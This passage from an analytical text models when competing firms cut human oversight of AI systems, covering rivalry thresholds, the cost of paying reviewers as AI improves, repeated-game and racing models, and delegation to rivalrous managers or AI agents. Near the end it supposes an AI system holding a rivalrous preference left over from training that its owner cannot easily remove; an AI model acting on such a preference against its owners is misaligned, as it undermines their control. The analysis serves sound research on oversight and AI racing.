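A small percentage error in c produces a percentage error in the threshold that is c/(c − t) times as large, which is five times here. The factor would be 2.5 if the transfer were 3, and 25 if it were 4.8. The estimate is therefore least reliable where a small weight is enough to start a race.

To report the threshold as a range, an analyst calculates the lower end from the lowest plausible c and the highest plausible t, and the upper end from the highest plausible c and the lowest plausible t. If c and t could each be wrong by 10 percent, the range runs from 4.5/4.4 − 1 = 0.02 to 5.5/3.6 − 1 = 0.53. If each could be wrong by 20 percent, the range runs from −0.17 to 0.88, and the model is then almost useless for predicting what competitors will do.

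These ranges assume that the errors in c and t can go in opposite directions. But if the analyst has overestimated the whole market, both may be too high by the same percentage, which leaves the threshold unchanged. It is therefore better to estimate the ratio c/t directly where possible, perhaps by asking how many customers a firm would lose through mistakes for each one it would win through speed.

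A range can also be turned into probabilities if we assume that every value within 10 percent of 5 and of 4 is equally likely, and that the two errors are independent. The next table shows the probability that the true threshold lies below a given weight.

| Competitor's weight (w) | Probability that cutting dominates |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 32% |
| 0.3 | 68% |
| 0.4 | 91% |
| 0.5 | Over 99% |

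So even a perfect measurement of w would leave a forecast uncertain for weights near 0.25.

A small error in c or a changes the prediction more if behaviour jumps. At a weight of 0.3 in the two-choice game, raising c from 5 to 5.5 changes the prediction from cutting everything to cutting nothing. If competitors can cut gradually, with b at 10, the predicted cut is 7 percent when a is 4.5, 2 percent when a is 5 and nothing when a is 5.5. An analyst who isn't sure of c should therefore check whether anything restores the jump before spending much effort on a better estimate.

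### When better AI moves the threshold

A competitor can start cutting oversight without becoming more rivalrous, because a small fall in c can be enough. In the two-choice game, it cuts when c is less than (1 + w)t. With a weight w of 0.2 and a transfer t of 4, the threshold is 4.8, so a competitor with a c of 5 starts cutting if c falls by just over 4 percent.

Better AI can lower c in two ways. If the AI makes fewer mistakes, oversight prevents less harm. Better AI can also make human vigilance more expensive, which Bastani and Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. A firm can't easily see how carefully a reviewer reads, so it may pay for correct results instead. But a reviewer who approves everything without reading still gets paid whenever the AI was right.

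Suppose the AI makes a mistake with probability p, and careful review catches every mistake but takes effort the reviewer values at k. Taking care raises the reviewer's chance of being paid by p, so the payment for a correct result has to be at least k/p. This minimum rises tenfold when mistakes fall from one in ten to one in a hundred.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises linearly with accuracy and reviewers are risk-neutral, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Under any rule that rewards only accuracy, however complicated, the payment needed grows without limit as mistakes become rarer.

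To see how this affects the threshold, suppose that unreviewed mistakes cost a firm 60 × p and that k is 0.1. The firm's own cost of cutting review is the harm that review prevents minus the reviewer's pay.

| AI error rate (p) | Harm prevented | Reviewer's pay | Own cost (c) | Threshold (w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| 9% | 5.4 | 1.1 | 4.3 | 0.07 |
| 8% | 4.8 | 1.25 | 3.55 | −0.11 |
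| 5% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.75 |

Lowering the AI's error rate by one percentage point reduces the threshold from 0.25 to 0.07. At an error rate of 4 percent, the pay exceeds the harm that reviewing prevents, and even a firm without rivals would stop reviewing. Most of the early fall in c comes from the AI's greater reliability, which also makes a cut less harmful. The rest comes from the price of vigilance, which doesn't reduce the harm from the remaining mistakes. At an error rate of 5 percent, these mistakes still cost an unsupervised firm 3.

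Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, lists ways a firm might respond to the paradox. The firm might delay advanced AI, rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Delay would appeal only to a firm that can tolerate falling behind, so competition makes it more likely that firms will drop the human check.

The paradox depends on how firms pay reviewers. Yin and colleagues show that a firm can plant mistakes in the AI's output and pay a bonus for each one a reviewer catches. The reviewer's effort then depends on the bonus and on how often the firm plants mistakes, and no longer on the AI's own error rate.

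Vigilance can become more expensive even if the AI is no more accurate. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work always succeeds and takes a worker 3 units of effort, while passable work succeeds 80 percent of the time and takes 1. To make careful work worthwhile for the worker, the firm has to pay (3 − 1)/(1 − 0.8) = 10 for success. If AI lowers the effort to 2.8 and 0.4 units, the payment rises to 12, although both kinds of work have become easier. This eventually causes another jump, when the firm switches to a cheaper job that asks only for passable work.

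Oversight may also prevent less than a firm assumes. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study by Alex Moehring and collaborators in which hundreds of radiologists did about as well on average with an AI tool as without it, even though the tool outperformed about three quarters of them. So a person's accuracy when working alone is a poor guide to what that person adds to an AI system. Skills may fade as well. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17 percent lower on tests of understanding and debugging than those who learned without it.

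Better AI doesn't always lower the threshold, because firms may trust it with more important work. If the error rate falls from 10 to 9 percent but the damage from each mistake rises from 60 to 70, c rises to 5.2 and the threshold to 0.30. Faster AI lowers the threshold by raising the transfer, t, since a rival's customers have more to gain by switching to a firm that doesn't wait for human approval. With c at 5.2, t would only have to rise from 4 to about 4.2 to bring the threshold back to 0.25.

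## Adding time, unequal positions and knowledge of rivals

In the running example, competitors choose once, start from equal positions and know each other's payoffs. Real competitors choose repeatedly, one is usually ahead, and each has to guess how good its rival's AI is. With repeated choices, the weight on relative payoffs at which cutting oversight becomes worthwhile can rise from 0.25 to nearly 1. A gap between competitors, or better information about that gap, can make a race either safer or more dangerous.

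### When the same competitors meet again

Suppose the two competitors play the running example repeatedly, and each keeps oversight until its rival cuts it, then cuts it forever. Game theorists call this rule a grim trigger. At a weight w of 0.5, a competitor that keeps oversight has a utility of 5 in every round. If it cuts oversight, it gets 6 once and then 2.5 in every later round, because its rival now cuts too. Compared with keeping oversight, it gains 1 immediately and loses 2.5 in each round after that.

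Whether the cut is worth it depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff in the next round. A δ of 0.8 can mean that a competitor is impatient, or that the contest has a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The later losses have a present value of 2.5 × δ/(1 − δ), which is more than the gain of 1 if δ is above 0.29.

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), which reports an experiment on people who play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, gives the standard condition. A grim trigger can sustain cooperation if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P), where T, R and P are the payoffs for defecting alone, cooperating together and defecting together. With the utilities from the running example, this becomes

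δ ≥ (4w − 1)/(4 − w).

Oversight can survive as long as the weight w is at most (1 + 4δ)/(4 + δ). This limit is 0.25 when δ is zero, as before. It rises to 0.67 when δ is 0.5 and to 0.875 when δ is 0.8.

At w = 1, however, the threat of a race doesn't deter a competitor at any discount factor below 1. The competitor cares only about its lead, so it loses nothing in a race that leaves both sides level.

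Shared harm makes the threat stronger for everyone else. If each cut also lowers both competitors' payoffs by 4, the threshold in a single round is 0.625. Repeating the game with a δ of 0.8 raises the threshold to 0.95.

The condition has to hold for both competitors. If δ is 0.8 and one competitor gives relative standing a weight of 0.9, the arrangement fails, however little the other cares about standing. Even if the condition holds for both, they may still cut oversight in every round, because that is also an equilibrium when each expects the other to do it.

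Repeating the game can also create a dilemma that a single round doesn't have. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, two players who are unsafe in every round earn more in total than two who are always safe, unless the risk of losing everything at the end is above about 13 percent.

### Late detection and decisive leads

The limit of 0.875 assumes that a rival sees a cut before the next round, but a firm can't easily see how many people review its competitor's AI agents. If the rival responds only after L rounds, the firm that cut oversight keeps its advantage for L rounds, and δ^L replaces δ in the condition. The next table uses δ = 0.8.

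| Rounds before the rival responds | Highest weight at which oversight can survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.48 |
| 12 | 0.31 |

If a round is a month and the cut stays hidden for a year, repetition adds very little to the one-round threshold.

The limit also assumes that no lead is decisive. Suppose that a lone cut has a probability q of settling the contest, so that the cutter gets 9 and its rival gets 6 in every later round. Then δ × (1 − q) replaces δ. With a δ of 0.8 and a q of one half, the limit falls to 0.59. If a lone cut always settles the contest, the limit is 0.25 again, because the rival can never retaliate.

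Decisive leads are a common assumption about advanced AI, so this seriously limits the reassurance that repeated play offers. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China and finds that repeated play makes competition worse, and that "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike worsen it further. Cooperation becomes possible in the model once the two countries also face shared risks that accumulate.

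### Slowing down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies supported him. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms could slow down together without a government to enforce it. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed that is slower than the firms' top speed, and a disaster is possible only while the leading AI is ahead of safety research. They use the term "pacing" for staying level with safety research.

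In a made-up example of the model, a firm's profit grows by 20 percent a year if it develops AI at full speed and shrinks by 10 percent a year if its rival does. Safety research moves at half speed, firms discount future profits by 30 percent a year, and the annual risk of disaster does not depend on how far AI is ahead of safety.

Profits grow by 10 percent a year if both firms race and by 5 percent if both pace. Both firms therefore prefer a race when the annual risk is below 5 percent and mutual pacing when it is above. Pacing can then be sustained by a grim trigger, the threat to race forever once the other firm races, if each firm sees at once what the other is doing. The threat is credible up to a risk of 10 percent, because a leading firm that slows to the pace of safety research gives up half of its own 20 percent growth. Above 10 percent, it is no longer an equilibrium for each firm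 to race whatever the other does.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that rivals see a firm's new models only when it deploys them. Before then, the firm can race in secret and build a lead that its rival never closes. Pacing can last only if the delay between building a model and deploying it is short enough. In the example, the longest delay that still allows pacing depends heavily on the risk.

| Annual risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which pacing survives |
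|---|---|
| 5% | 0 years |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% | Any delay |

A firm that races in secret endangers itself, so a higher risk makes cheating less attractive. A positive weight on standing would shorten the delays, because a secret lead also lowers the rival's profit. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay itself by letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, follow their internal progress.

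In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent. If monitoring is so poor that news of a stop travels too slowly, a firm that stops can't count on its rival to follow in time, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on how much each firm trusts its rival to be rational. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria, and with high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

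### When a laggard gambles

In the working draft *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing for a decisive technology from unequal positions. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and some chance of moving up a level each period. It can wait, or it can use a version of the technology whose capability is no higher than its knowledge. A more capable version is more likely to win the race, but a version at the limit of a state's knowledge is riskier than one a level below it. The reason to wait is that a state at level 3 can use the technology with no risk of failure or disaster.

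The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −e, but both get −1 in a disaster. Here e is enmity, on the same scale as in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. If the loser of a safe race gets 80 percent as much as the winner, an enmity of 0.3 corresponds to a weight w of about 0.23, and an enmity of 0.6 to about 0.59.

Suppose that the leader is at level 2 and the laggard at level 1, and consider a simple version that both can build. Each time a state tries it, nothing happens 86 percent of the time. For the leader, which understands it well, the other 14 percent consists of a 13 percent chance of winning and a 1 percent chance of disaster. For the laggard, it consists of a 3 percent chance of winning and an 11 percent chance of disaster. Each state has a 1 percent chance per period of learning more. Solving the model with these numbers, and with the more capable version set as in one of the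 draft's own examples, gives very different results at different levels of enmity:

- At an enmity of 0.5, the laggard waits. The total chance that the race ends in disaster is about 7 percent, and it would be about the same if the laggard caught up.
- At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard tries the technology, even though it is almost four times as likely to cause a disaster as to win. The total chance of disaster is about 41 percent. If the laggard caught up, it would fall to about 7 percent, because both states would then understand the simple version.

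The laggard gambles at an enmity of 0.9 because it will almost certainly lose if it waits, and losing is nearly as bad as a disaster. In general, Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard gambles when its enmity is high and its technology is good enough to have a real effect. Under those conditions, a close race is safer than an unequal one. If the laggard is too far behind to have a chance, or doesn't much mind losing, it waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. So a close race isn't a reliable sign that competitors are about to cut oversight, and an analyst also has to know how much the laggard minds losing.

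### Why safer technology can raise the total risk

Stafford and colleagues also vary the risk of each use of the most capable version a state can build. They keep the risk of the version one level below at 5 percent. At an enmity of 0.3, they find that behaviour changes when the risk of the most capable version is about 17 percent and again when it is about 20 percent. Solving the model with their numbers puts the second change at 21 percent. At an enmity of 0.6, the changes come at about 31 and 34 percent. The total risk in the table is the chance that a race with a leader and a laggard ends in disaster.

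| What the states do | Risk per attempt, e = 0.3 | Total risk, e = 0.3 | Risk per attempt, e = 0.6 | Total risk, e = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always go to their limit | Below 17% | 5–18% | Below 31% | 5–33% |
| The laggard waits, and both go to their limit only if they draw level | 17–21% | 9–10% | 31–34% | 11–12% |
| Neither goes to its limit until the technology is safe | Above 21% | 4% | Above 34% | 8% |

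At an enmity of 0.3, an improvement that lowers the risk of each attempt from 22 to 16 percent raises the total risk from about 4 percent to about 17 percent. The states had held back because the technology was so dangerous, and the improvement removes that reason. A further improvement lowers the total risk, because the states are already at their limit and can't become any less careful.

Stafford and colleagues apply this to autonomous weapons. They observed in 2022 that major militaries kept a human in the loop because they feared terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety might lead governments to decide they no longer need the human, even though substantial risks remain.

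Lower enmity never raises the total risk in this model, provided the states settle on the safest equilibrium. The draft is preliminary, and the percentages depend on numbers that Stafford and colleagues chose for illustration. The pattern is more robust than the percentages, because they also find it when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, when no level of knowledge is completely safe, and with more than two states.

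### What happens when teams know their own strength

An earlier section described a version of Armstrong and colleagues' race in which no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If capability varies between 0 and 1 (a μ of 1), two teams take no risk until enmity exceeds 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the race for teams that know more.

Suppose first that every team knows every team's capability. Let Δ be the gap between the best team and the next best. To overtake, the runner-up has to choose a safety level that is lower than the leader's by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up gets s − Δ by overtaking and (1 − e) × s by letting the leader win. It is indifferent when

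s = Δ/e.

The leader chooses this level, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. If the enmity is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the race has a 60 percent chance of ending in disaster. If the teams are evenly matched, the leader takes no precautions, however small the enmity is.

For two teams and a μ of 1, the average chance of disaster is e − e²/3, where e is the teams' enmity. Any enmity above zero now creates some risk, so there is no longer a threshold below which the race is safe. If the loser gets 80 percent as much as the winner, even teams with a weight w of zero have an enmity of 0.2 and a 19 percent chance of disaster. Without any information, the same teams would be completely safe at any weight up to 0.5.

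Now suppose that each team knows only its own capability, x. In equilibrium, its safety level is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

where n is the number of teams, or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Weak teams take the most risk. They rarely win, so their carelessness rarely hurts them. For two teams and a μ of 1, the chance of disaster is 1 − 2/(3(1 + e)).

| Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
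|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 49% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.8 | 38% | 63% | 59% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

The top of the private-knowledge column looks wrong. As enmity approaches zero, the formula gives a safety level of x and a one-third chance of disaster, but two teams that don't care who wins have no reason to take any risk.

The formula is correct for any enmity above zero, however small. The jump at zero comes from the model's assumption that the team with the highest score (its capability minus its safety level) always wins. The weakest teams cut safety because they have almost nothing to lose. Slightly stronger teams then have to cut as well to stay ahead of them, and so on up the scale. When enmity is tiny, all the teams end up with nearly the same score, so a team can overtake many rivals with a minute cut in safety. A real race is unlikely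 to be so finely balanced.

Sharing more information can raise or lower the risk of disaster, depending on μ and enmity. With a μ of 1, telling both teams everything is safer than letting each know only its own capability, for any enmity below 1. With a μ of 3, where capability counts for more, full disclosure is more dangerous once enmity exceeds about 0.15. When teams know only their own capability, a disaster requires the winner, and therefore every team, to be weak, which becomes very unlikely as μ grows. Under full disclosure, it only requires the top two teams to be close in capability.

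For the same reason, adding teams can make a race with private knowledge safer. With a μ of 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

### When luck helps decide the winner

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. In its model, a higher score only makes winning more likely, and how much more likely depends on a number m, which the paper calls decisiveness. A team whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 55 percent of the time when m is 2 and 73 percent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' race.

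Luck brings the threshold back. When both teams are completely safe, a tiny cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε times m, times its chance of winning, times its rival's. Each unit of extra chance is worth e. The cut also adds a risk of ε that matters only if the team wins. The gain is smaller than the loss if

e × m × (rival's chance of winning) < 1.

A rival's chance of winning can't exceed 1, so both teams choose complete safety if enmity, e, is at most 1/m, regardless of what they know about each other. This limit is 0.5 when m is 2 and 0.1 when m is 10, and the safe range disappears only when the better score always wins. If the loser keeps 80 percent of the winner's payoff, the threshold weight is 0.5 when m is 2, and no weight is certain to be safe when m is above 5.

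Whether disclosure helps also depends on decisiveness (m). Disclosure can reveal that two teams are far apart in capability, which makes them compete less, or that they are close, which makes them cut safety. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is higher. They conclude that openness is better early on, when nobody is sure what works, and secrecy is better when the last steps are clear. In their model, teams that know no one's capability, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams that know only their own.

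Their historical cases show that disclosure can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s, the United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and hurried to catch up. By 1961, it had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 missiles to its own 40, so honest disclosure might have slowed the race. By contrast, the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik that a rival it had underestimated was ahead, and sped up a satellite programme that had been running late. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because nobody measured enmity or decisiveness at the time.

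Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where the loser's technology can cause a disaster. Each team then bears a smaller share of the consequences of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If the winner and the loser contribute equally to overall safety, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities and have an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level a quarter lower than they would if only the winner's technology mattered, unless that level was already at its maximum.

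### Deploying first or waiting to learn

Information can also come from tests or from watching what happens to a rival. Choi and colleagues study two firms that each have a new AI system and can deploy it now or test it first. Deploying before the tests are finished is one way to cut oversight.

Suppose two firms have systems so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe, with a 55 percent chance that they are unsafe. In each of two periods, the market is worth 100 in total to firms that deploy safe systems, and firms that deploy unsafe ones lose 100 in total. Firms that deploy at the same time share the gain or loss equally. By the second period, tests reveal whether the systems are safe, and firms withdraw any that are unsafe. If only one firm deploys early and its system is safe, it keeps 65 percent of the market when the other firm enters. The table shows the expected payoff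 of the firm that chooses the row.

| | Rival waits | Rival deploys early |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 22.5 | 15.75 |
| **Deploy early** | 19.25 | 17.5 |

This is a stag hunt. Choi and colleagues describe early deployment by both firms as a race to the bottom driven by the fear of missing out. A firm that deploys alone bears the whole expected loss of 10 in the first period, but if both deploy, each bears half.

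The firms in this model care only about their own profits. Adding a weight on the rival's payoff gives the same formula as in the running example. Deploying early costs a firm 10 and takes 6.75 from a rival that waits (15 percent of the market, times a 45 percent chance that the systems are safe). Early deployment is dominant when w is above 10/6.75 − 1, or about 0.48.

| First mover's share of the later market | Taken from a rival that waits | Weights from 0 to 1 at which early deployment dominates |
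|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.5 | None |
| 65% | 6.75 | Above 0.48 |
| 70% | 9 | Above 0.11 |
| 75% | 11.25 | All |

The similarity of the two systems matters as much as the first mover's share. If their risks were independent, both would be safe only 20 percent of the time, and a firm that deployed early would often have no competitor to take customers from. For a first mover with a 65 percent share, the expected transfer would fall from 6.75 to about 3, and waiting would be better at every weight.

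The table assumes that tests are perfect. If tests are poor and the firms' systems are similar, a firm may learn more by watching its rival's customers than by testing its own product. The rival's early deployment, which is a reason to hurry when tests are good, then becomes a reason to wait.

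## Deciding where the weight comes from

So far, w has been a given number. A competitor may care about its relative standing for several reasons. It may dislike its rival's success, or fear what the rival will do with a lead. Its owners may have deliberately given its managers or AI systems the objective of beating the rival, or it may have copied whoever was ahead. Any of these reasons could produce a weight of 0.3 today, but the events that would change the weight later depend on which reason is behind it.

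### A taste for winning

Some people like to beat others. Miller and Pazgal (2002), in *Relative Performance as a Strategic Commitment Mechanism*, argue that business people are naturally rivalrous, citing athletes who would rather win an Olympic event than hold the world record. They base this on common experience rather than measurement. They also assume that no manager cares more about the rival's profit than about their own firm's, which keeps w at or below 1.

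If the weight is a taste, the method of the earlier sections applies unchanged. The weight belongs to the people in charge, so it can change when they do. In the running example, a chief executive with a weight of 0.2 would keep oversight and a successor with a weight of 0.3 would cut it, even with the same own cost and transfer. A competitor with such a taste may also count the rival's share of a shared harm as a gain, which lowers the threshold.

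### Fear of how a rival will use its lead

A competitor with no such taste may still worry about falling behind if its rival could use a lead against it. Powell built a game-theoretic model in which states' concern for relative gains depends on the constraints they face. The model captures many of the differences between realist and institutionalist theories as special cases. According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Powell later added that the debate had mistaken effects for causes, since how much a state cares about relative gains depends on how secure it is, for example on whether attack is easier than defence. The essay also argues against Grieco's explanation, the absence of a world government, because that absence is constant and the concern varies.

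In the running example, suppose that a competitor that finishes ahead can then take an amount equal to its lead from the other. That lead is 3 when it alone has cut oversight. Taking this amount reduces its own payoff by F, perhaps through legal fees or, for states, fighting. Neither competitor cares about standing, so each wants only the highest total for itself.

| Cost of using the lead (F) | Lone cutter ends with | Lone keeper ends with | Result |
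|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 3 | Cutting is dominant |
| 1 | 11 | 3 | Cutting is dominant |
| 2.5 | 9.5 | 3 | Stag hunt |
| 4 | 9 | 6 | Keeping is dominant |

When using the lead is free, the payoffs are the same as those Grieco's function gives with k = 1, or w = 0.5. These competitors are only looking ahead, though an observer might conclude that they are rivalrous. When F is above 3, no competitor would use a lead, and the apparent concern for standing disappears.

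The chance of being able to use a lead matters too. If using it is free but possible only with probability p, each unit of lead is worth p to the leader and costs the laggard p. This is the function with k = p, so

w = p/(1 + p).

Cutting is dominant when p is above one third, because w is then above the threshold of 0.25. Even if a lead is certain to be used, w is only 0.5. If each cut also did a shared harm of 4, the threshold would be 0.625, so this kind of fear would not make cutting dominant. Fear could produce a weight above 0.5 only if a competitor could take more than its lead, for example by driving its rival out of the market.

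A competitor may also fear its rival's lead without intending to exploit a lead of its own. With F at zero, it gets 9 by cutting oversight alone, which is less than it gets when both keep oversight, so it keeps oversight if it trusts its rival to do the same. If the rival cuts, it gets 3 by keeping oversight and 5 by cutting, so it cuts too. This is a stag hunt, and the competitor behaves as if it disliked being behind (an α of 1) but took no pleasure in being ahead.

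Competition can also create the danger that drives it. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states can limit how much they arm, but only to levels at which each still prefers peace to war. When one state arms to deter the other, it gets less value from peace, so the other has more reason to fear an attack and arms as well. If the same is true of AI, a weight estimated before a race will be too low once the race has begun.

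### Giving a delegate a rivalrous objective

Owners who want only profit can still gain by handing decisions to someone who wants to beat competitors. Miller and Pazgal illustrate this with two firms that simultaneously choose how much to produce. The price is 1 minus their total output, and production costs nothing.

If both managers maximise profit, each chooses the output q that maximises q × (1 − q − rival's output). The best choice is half of what the rival leaves of the market, or (1 − rival's output)/2. When both do this, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

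Now suppose that firm 2 hires a manager who maximises the difference between the two profits, which corresponds to w = 1. The difference is (q₂ − q₁) × (1 − q₁ − q₂), and this multiplies out to

(q₂ − q₂²) − (q₁ − q₁²).

Whatever firm 1 does, the manager gets the largest difference by producing 1/2. Firm 1's best response is to produce half of the remaining 1/2, which is 1/4. The price is then 1/4, so firm 2 earns 1/8 and firm 1 earns 1/16. Firm 2 earns more than before because it hired a manager who doesn't try to maximise its profit. But if both firms hire such managers, each produces 1/2, the price falls to zero and neither firm earns anything.

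| | Rival's manager maximises profit | Rival's manager maximises the difference |
|---|---|---|
| **Own manager maximises profit** | 1/9, 1/9 | 1/16, 1/8 |
| **Own manager maximises the difference** | 1/8, 1/16 | 0, 0 |

With only these two kinds of manager, the owners are playing chicken. Miller and Pazgal let owners choose any weight up to 1 and find many equilibria, in all of which the firms earn 3/16 between them, less than the 2/9 they would earn if both managers maximised profit. In the only symmetric equilibrium, both owners choose managers with a weight of 1/3, and each firm earns 3/32, or about 0.094. An owner who switched to a profit-maximising manager would earn only 0.09, because the rival would take a larger share of the market. Both owners would be better off with profit-maximising managers, earning 0.111 each, but either could then earn 0.12 by switching to a manager with a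 weight of 1/3. Owners who can choose only weights of 0 and 1/3 therefore face a prisoner's dilemma.

Rivalry is profitable here because it makes the other firm back off. When an aggressive move makes the other firm more aggressive instead, owners do better with a cooperative manager. *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation* (Miller and Pazgal, 2001) studies firms that sell similar products. Suppose each firm's sales are 1 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. If the firms choose quantities, owners give their managers a w of 0.2, and delegation lowers each firm's profit from 0.48 to 0.469. If the firms choose prices, owners give them a w of −1/3, so each manager counts a third of the rival's profit as a gain. These managers charge more, which encourages the rival to charge more too, and delegation raises each firm's profit from 0.444 to the same 0.469.

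In the running example, an owner has no strategic reason to choose a rivalrous delegate. The rival's best choice is the same whatever the delegate does, so a delegate that cuts oversight only lowers its owner's payoff from 10 to 9, or from 6 to 5.

The strategic reason returns if the rival would respond by keeping oversight. In the version of the example where each competitor gets 4 when both cut, suppose the rival has a weight of 0.3. The rival cuts if it expects its opponent to keep oversight, so a careful owner gets 6. An owner whose delegate is certain to cut gets 9, because the rival then keeps oversight. If both owners appoint such delegates, they get 4 each.

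Pay can also unintentionally make managers care about outperforming rivals. When the same unpredictable events affect every firm in an industry, an owner can judge a manager's effort better by comparing the firm's profit with its rivals'. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, point out that a firm that bases its managers' pay on this comparison may get an advantage it didn't plan.

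### When rivalrous players earn more than their rivals

Koçkesen and colleagues ask how general this advantage is. They study games in which all players face the same material payoffs. Some players care only about their own payoff, and others also value its ratio to the average. If only one player cares about standing and it ends up acting differently from the rest, they prove that it earns more than everyone else in two broad classes of games:

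- Games in which a higher action by one player makes the others want to raise theirs, as with prices.
- Games in which a higher action makes the others want to lower theirs, as with output. Here a higher action must also consistently help or consistently hurt the other players, and the game must have only one equilibrium when everyone cares only about their own payoff.

If several players care about relative standing, the results also require a tight link between actions and payoffs, for example that the firm with the larger output always earns more.

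The requirement of a single equilibrium matters because, without it, a player who cares about standing can end up with the lower payoff. Koçkesen and colleagues give the example of a game of chicken. If both players yield, each gets 10, and if both fight, each gets 1. If only one fights, the fighter gets 15 and the other gets 5. Suppose one player cares only about money and is set on fighting. The player who cares about standing gets 5 by yielding and 1 by fighting back, so it may yield even though it dislikes being behind. With the linear function used here, it yields if its w is below about 0.29. With a higher weight, it would fight whatever its rival did, and a rival that knew this would yield.

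These results compare players with one another, not with what they would have earned if nobody had cared about standing. In the pricing example above, suppose one manager maximises the difference in profits and the other maximises profit. The rivalrous firm charges 0.5 and earns 0.406, while its rival charges 0.625 and earns 0.391. The rivalrous firm is ahead, but it would have earned 0.444 if both managers had maximised profit. Likewise, in the running example, a competitor with a weight of 0.3 that faces one with a weight of zero gets 9 to its rival's 6, but it would have got 10 by keeping oversight.

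An owner who understood this would not choose the rivalrous manager in the pricing example. Whether a firm benefits from caring about its relative standing therefore depends on whether we compare its result with its rival's or with the result it could have had.

### Whether AI delegates can make such a commitment

A delegate's objective can influence a rival only if the rival knows about it before choosing and believes it will not change. Miller and Pazgal assume that managers learn each other's attitudes before they compete and that a manager's personality is fixed. Koçkesen and colleagues assume that the manager's contract is common knowledge and set aside the objection that rivals may be unable to see it.

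The duopoly shows what happens if either assumption fails. Suppose firm 2 secretly tells its delegate to maximise the difference. Firm 1 expects an ordinary competitor and produces 1/3, while the delegate produces 1/2. The price falls to 1/6, and the secret instruction reduces firm 2's profit to 1/12, from the 1/9 it would have earned with an ordinary delegate.

Now suppose that firm 1 can see the objective of firm 2's delegate, but firm 2 can change it later. Once firm 1 has limited its output to 1/4, firm 2's most profitable output is 3/8, which earns it 9/64 instead of 1/8. Firm 2 would therefore like to reset its delegate to maximise profit. If firm 1 expects this, it has no reason to limit its output.

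AI delegates usually fail both tests, because a rival can't normally see the instructions a firm gives its agents and the firm can rewrite them in minutes. A public promise to be aggressive is therefore weak evidence, since any firm could make it. Removing the human reviewers altogether would be more convincing if rehiring them took months. A firm could also let an outside inspector confirm which model and instructions it uses and report any changes. Such inspection could help competitors agree to keep oversight, or help one of them commit to cutting it.

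However, an AI system might have a rivalrous preference that nobody chose, perhaps left over from its training. The system's owner might not be able to remove it easily, in which case it would be hard to change, as the theory requires. The next section covers attempts to measure such preferences.

If the weight comes from strategy, the threshold analysis has to distinguish the delegate's weight, which determines whether oversight is cut, from the owner's weight, which may be zero and determines whether the owner is better off as a result. An analyst who interviews only the owners could find no rivalry and wrongly expect them to keep oversight.

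### When competitors copy whoever is ahead

Firms often imitate successful rivals without working out why they succeeded. In the running example, the lone cutter gets 9 and the lone keeper gets 6. A keeper that copies the more successful firm will cut too, and both will end up with 5. This can happen even if neither firm cares about its standing, because the keeper copies whichever firm is ahead.

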